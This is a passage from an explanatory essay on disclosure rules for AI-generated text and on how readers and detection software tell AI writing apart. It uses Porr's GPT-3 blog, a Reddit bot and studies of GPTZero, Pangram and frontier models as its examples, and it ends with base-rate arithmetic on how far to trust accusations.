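The EU AI Act's rule on text about matters of public interest would probably not apply to a post like Porr's. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* reports that the European Commission's guidelines interpret public interest broadly, to include politics, justice, public health, consumer safety, and scientific or financial developments open to public debate. Advice to think creatively every day hardly fits any of these topics, though a post on exercise comes closer to public health. The Act also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which might well describe a student's experiment.

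If the rule did cover the post, Porr would have trouble claiming the exception for human review. The guidelines require a substantive review, and Porr only picked an output and made small corrections, mainly to hide GPT-3's part in it. The Guardian op-ed, on whether humans should fear AI, is plainly of public interest, but it would probably qualify for the exception because the newspaper's editors cut and rearranged it and the newspaper took responsibility for the result. So neither of Porr's best-known GPT-3 texts would be likely to need a label under the Act.

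The companies that supply the models have a separate duty: they must put machine-readable marks on AI output so that software can recognize it. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market in August. A person reading a blog wouldn't learn anything from such a mark alone.

Some publishers' rules are stricter than the law. Apple tells publishers on its news service to add a label, in the byline and in the article's data, to articles that AI generated or helped to generate, unless a journalist composed the piece and checked all the information. Porr's posts would need the label there. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed when they didn't need to, while others posted low-effort generated text under a note claiming they had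 edited it substantially. In July 2026 the forum decided to try labelling posts automatically, using a detector's score.

Hacker News treats generated comments and generated articles differently. Its moderators had always considered generated comments a breach of the ban on bots, though in 2025 dang was still reluctant to put this in the formal guidelines. The site did so on 11 March 2026, according to AIToolly (2026), and the guidelines now forbid generated and AI-edited comments. No such rule existed for articles when dang answered levkk's request that July, so a user could still have submitted a post like Porr's, but readers would have been less receptive than in 2020. In dang's view, they had developed an "allergy" to prose that sounds machine-made and gave it low status as soon as they noticed. He planned to have users state a reason when they flag a post, with AI generation as one of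 the choices. When a user asked whether that made a generated article a flaggable offense, he replied that he didn't know for sure yet.

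## Telling AI-written text from human writing, in 2020 and now

The commenters who attributed the Adolos post to GPT-3 had only its prose as evidence. They were right, but in tests from that period, most people did no better than chance at identifying GPT-3's writing. Software now does far better, as do some people who use language models for their own writing.

There are three ways to find out whether a machine wrote a text. A reader can judge the prose, software can analyze it, or someone can look for evidence outside the text, such as drafts, server logs, the speed at which an account posts, or a confession. Outside evidence is often the most conclusive, but readers of an anonymous blog usually have none. Nearly everyone who knows that Adolos used GPT-3 knows because Porr confessed.

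### How detectors work

Early detectors relied on the same word predictions that language models use to write. People use unlikely words more often than a program that keeps picking likely ones. To measure this, a detector uses its own language model to rank all possible next words by probability at each point in a text, then checks where the actual word falls in the ranking.

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presented a tool that shows these ranks as colors. Words among the model's ten most likely are green, others in the top 100 are yellow, others in the top 1,000 are red, and the rest are purple. A sample from GPT-2 came out almost entirely green and yellow, while a New York Times article had much more red and purple. Overall, words from outside the top 100 appeared about 2.4 times as often in the human texts as in the generated ones.

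According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero also uses word probabilities. It measures perplexity, which is higher when a language model gives the words lower probabilities. If the model gave each word a probability of 1 in 20, the text has a perplexity of 20. GPTZero also measures burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies over the text. This approach can fail because some people write predictably, and users can make a program's writing less predictable by increasing the randomness, though this also makes the text less coherent.

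The other main approach is to train a classifier. Developers collect many human and machine texts, label them, and adjust a program until it can tell the two groups apart. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) describes early classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa, language models used mainly to analyze text. A classifier can pick up on any regular difference between the groups, including ones nobody has thought of, but its verdicts are hard to explain, and it may do badly on kinds of writing that were missing from its training. Pangram and Originality.ai, two other commercial detectors, are classifiers. Pangram's developers also use "hard-negative mining", in which they find human texts that the detector wrongly flags and train it further on those.

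### The tests that framed the debate

OpenAI had tested readers before Porr did. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site Newser and had the model write an article of about 200 words for each. Around 80 Americans then saw either the real article or GPT-3's under each headline and said which they thought it was. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A similar group got 86% on articles from a small model deliberately made bad, so participants could evidently spot poor machine text. With articles of about 500 words, accuracy on GPT-3 was again 52%.

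The researchers selected the outputs with a program, so nobody had picked out the best ones. In that respect, their results are better evidence of GPT-3's ability than the Adolos blog, where Porr chose each output and corrected giveaways. But accuracy varied widely from article to article. Only 12% of answers were right for the most convincing article, compared with 61% for the least convincing, in which a television host tells the actor Joaquin Phoenix "You can change your mind" three times in a row.

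Gehrmann and colleagues had tested their coloring tool on 35 students in a language-processing course, using single paragraphs. The students had 90 seconds to judge five texts without the tool, then judged five more with it, and their accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. The machine texts came from GPT-2 and from Heliograf, the Washington Post's program for reporting local sports and elections, so this test doesn't show how much the tool would have helped against GPT-3.

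Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, used shorter passages of about 100 words from stories, news articles and recipes. They recruited 780 people through a website for small paid tasks and gave each person five passages. Those who had to tell GPT-2 from human writers were right 57.9% of the time, and those who got GPT-3 were right 49.9% of the time. The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on new participants. The most effective kind, three practice passages with the answers explained, raised accuracy only to 55%.

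The judges' explanations suggest why they did so badly. They commented on spelling, grammar and style nearly twice as often as on what the text said, although GPT-3 was good at all three. One judge was sure that AI usually has terrible grammar. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human and others as a sign of a machine.

All these participants knew that a machine had written some of the texts, and they had to give an answer for each. Hacker News readers in July 2020 had no such warning and could close the page. The tests therefore probably overstate how many ordinary readers would suspect a machine without being prompted.

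The tests averaged everyone's answers, but on a forum one perceptive reader can alert the others, provided they listen. Unlike the test participants, forum users can also look up an account's other posts or question the author. The 52% figure is therefore a poor guide to whether a forum as a whole will catch a machine-written post, though it suggests that reading more carefully wouldn't have helped most Adolos readers much.

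### How two forums caught machine text

In the autumn of 2020, a GPT-3 bot using the account name thegentlemetre posted about once a minute on AskReddit, a section of Reddit with more than 30 million users. It continued for over a week, according to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020). The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* reports that some of its posts got hundreds of upvotes, including one about homeless people living in elevator shafts. When asked what scared it more than dying, the bot replied that nothing really did, except perhaps "the uncertainty of fear itself".

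The account's posting speed gave it away. A Reddit user asked how anyone could write so many long, deep posts so quickly, and Gizmodo notes that some replies came within a minute of the question. Philip Winston, a software engineer, saw this complaint and read through the posts, which reminded him of text he had seen from GPT-3. He shared his theory on Reddit, and another user there matched the style to Philosopher AI, a service built on GPT-3, according to the report preserved in the AI Incident Database.

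The Reddit account's prose helped people identify the program, but only after the account's behavior had made them look. Porr's posting pace gave no such clue, since a post a day is normal for a keen blogger. The Reddit account's operator could have avoided the first complaint by posting less often.

The blog post *Content authored by ChatGPT front pages* describes a later article, written by ChatGPT, that reached the Hacker News front page. The prose made readers suspicious, and a commenter's detector seemed to confirm that the text was AI-written. But the blogger couldn't reproduce the result with an OpenAI detector, so the software's result alone was weak evidence. The poster's admission settled the matter, and the discussion died at around 50 points. The blogger thought that slight editing, or a few added links and citations, might have let the article pass unnoticed.

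### How well readers do now

Some people have become very good at recognizing AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words, half written by people and half by models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first batch of 60, four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, did about as badly as the judges of 2021. They caught 57% of the AI articles but mistook about half of the human ones for AI-written. Five people who often used the models for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and misjudged only about 4% of the human ones. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

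This doesn't mean every frequent user can do it. The researchers found one excellent judge, then recruited four more people with a similar background, and five people is a small sample. Individually, they were also less reliable than the vote. One of them identified nearly all the articles from two earlier models but only 17% of those from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, because its contractions and slang seemed human. Another mistook 30% of the human articles in one batch for AI writing.

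The experts relied most on vocabulary, such as "crucial" and "testament", and on sentence patterns such as lists of exactly three things. These are common in chatbot writing. GPT-3 was not yet a chatbot in 2020, so people who are good at recognizing ChatGPT's writing might do less well on the Adolos posts.

People without this experience have apparently improved little. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes one in which university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes that humans can't tell the difference, based on 1,054 participants who rated news texts, but its evidence is too weak for so firm a conclusion. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, which leaves very few human ones for comparison, and the models were old by 2026. The reported counts are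 also inconsistent, since 1,054 people who each rated at least five texts would have given more than 5,000 ratings, and the paper reports 2,318.

Nobody had asked Hacker News readers to look for AI, so evidence about how people notice it unprompted is closer to their situation. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 11,882 cases in which English Wikipedia editors had tagged a page as AI-generated, and also surveyed students in Vermont. The students thought neutral, unemotional writing sounded like AI, while the editors were suspicious of enthusiasm and promotional language. Both groups seem to notice writing that doesn't suit its setting, which is some evidence of AI but is also common in bad human writing. Self-help is supposed to sound vague and encouraging, so the Adolos post fitted in well by this standard.

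Morgenstern and colleagues didn't check whether the editors were right. They also asked the students why someone in a sample conversation might say "this feels very chatgpt". Some took it as criticism of the other person's attitude rather than a remark about who wrote the text. Hacker News users had similarly treated a mention of GPT-3 as an insult.

### How well software does now

Detectors had a deservedly bad reputation until recently. A much-cited 2023 paper found 14 tools "neither accurate nor reliable", according to Indicator. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, got much better results from commercial tools. They took about 2,000 human passages, including blogs, news and restaurant reviews, and had four language models write counterparts, according to Chicago Booth, their business school. Pangram was the only detector that could keep false positives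 to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. The Decoder reports that GPTZero and Originality.ai did well on longer texts but struggled with very short ones. Free tools still misjudged up to 78% of human text as AI-written, according to BFI's research brief of the same title (2025).

Epoch AI repeated the exercise with detector versions from June 2026, on passages of about 500 words. The 495 human passages came from 99 established authors and dated from before 2022, so language models are very unlikely to have helped write them. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. When a model wrote from a simple request, each detector missed at most two of 297 passages. When the model imitated an author's style after seeing five of their passages, the detectors missed 10% to 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect. For blog posts, Pangram missed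 4% of the imitations and Originality.ai missed 19%.

General-purpose language models can now do the same job. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Anthropic's Claude whether AI had written a story the magazine had published, but by November this was a sensible thing to ask. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave models a single document and simply asked them to judge who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents in English, while Pangram flagged none. This hardly worked two years earlier. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o from 2024 got 55% of its judgments of the prose right, while Claude Fable 5.2 got 94%.

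One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the result is consistent with Epoch AI's. The public test documents may have been in the models' training data, so the team also tested 200 stories from after the training ended, and accuracy fell only slightly. People who disguise AI text can still get much of it past detectors.

Text that a person wrote and a model then edited is harder to classify, because it isn't clear what the right answer is. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one of their collections changed only about 2% of the words. By that definition, the best model recognized 81% of such texts. Pangram's developers apply the label "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram's detector on these texts.

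*IdeaLens* (2026) reports a test on 4,145 human drafts that went through eight rounds of AI editing. Pangram 4, an earlier version of the detector, flagged none of the original drafts and up to 48.5% of the edited ones as the model's share of the wording grew. The paper counts all of these flags as false positives because the ideas were still the person's. By the last round, though, a model had written almost every word, so the flags were correct about the wording, and the detector missed about half of these texts.

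Pangram was much stricter in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), where it flagged 64% to 80% of research abstracts that a model had lightly edited. GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Neither flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015. A scientist who asks a chatbot to polish an abstract may therefore get the same verdict as one who asks it to write the whole abstract.

Pangram and GPTZero also have a "mixed" verdict for texts that are part human and part AI. That verdict would suit the Adolos posts, which had human introductions and generated bodies, but it is less reliable than a clear "AI" verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false positives on pre-ChatGPT essays when only a clear "AI" verdict counted. When the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones, GPTZero's false positives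 rose about tenfold.

### How far to believe an accusation

If AI text is rare, most of the posts that even a good detector flags can be human-written. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. These rates are assumed, but they are close to the five experts' average in their first batch. The table shows the results for 1,000 posts.

| | 10 posts are AI-written | 500 posts are AI-written |
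|---|---|---|
| AI-written posts flagged | 9 | 450 |
| Human posts wrongly flagged | 49.5 | 25 |
| Share of flagged posts that are AI-written | 15% | 95% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the first, there are so many human posts that 5% of them outnumber all the AI posts. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = c × p ÷ (c × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of posts that are AI-written, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human posts that it wrongly flags.

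The same reasoning applies to a person who accuses a post of being AI-written. So few people could use GPT-3 in July 2020 that hardly any Hacker News posts can have come from it, and even someone as perceptive as the assumed detector would usually have been wrong to name it. Most people were much less perceptive. The judges in the 2021 experiment called about a third of GPT-3's passages machine-written, but they said the same of about a third of the human passages, so an accusation from one of them was no evidence. A popular post also has thousands of readers, and a few of them may suspect a machine no matter who wrote it. Users who doubted the accusations against Adolos therefore had good reason to, although the accusers turned out to be right.

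The same accusation is more likely to be right now because AI text is common. If 30% of posts are AI-written, the low end of Spennemann's estimate for active web pages, 89% of the assumed detector's flags are right. The reliability of the best current software's flags depends much less on how common AI text is. With the 97% detection rate and 0.01% false-positive rate that Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon, about 99% of flags would be right even if only 10 posts in 1,000 were AI-written, as long as the posts resembled the test documents and nobody had used AI just to edit them.

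A human author's risk of being falsely accused doesn't fall as AI text spreads, because the assumed detector flags 5% of human posts in both columns of the table. But in the second column, 95% of flagged posts are AI-written, so the 25 people wrongly flagged will find it much harder to convince anyone that they wrote their own posts.
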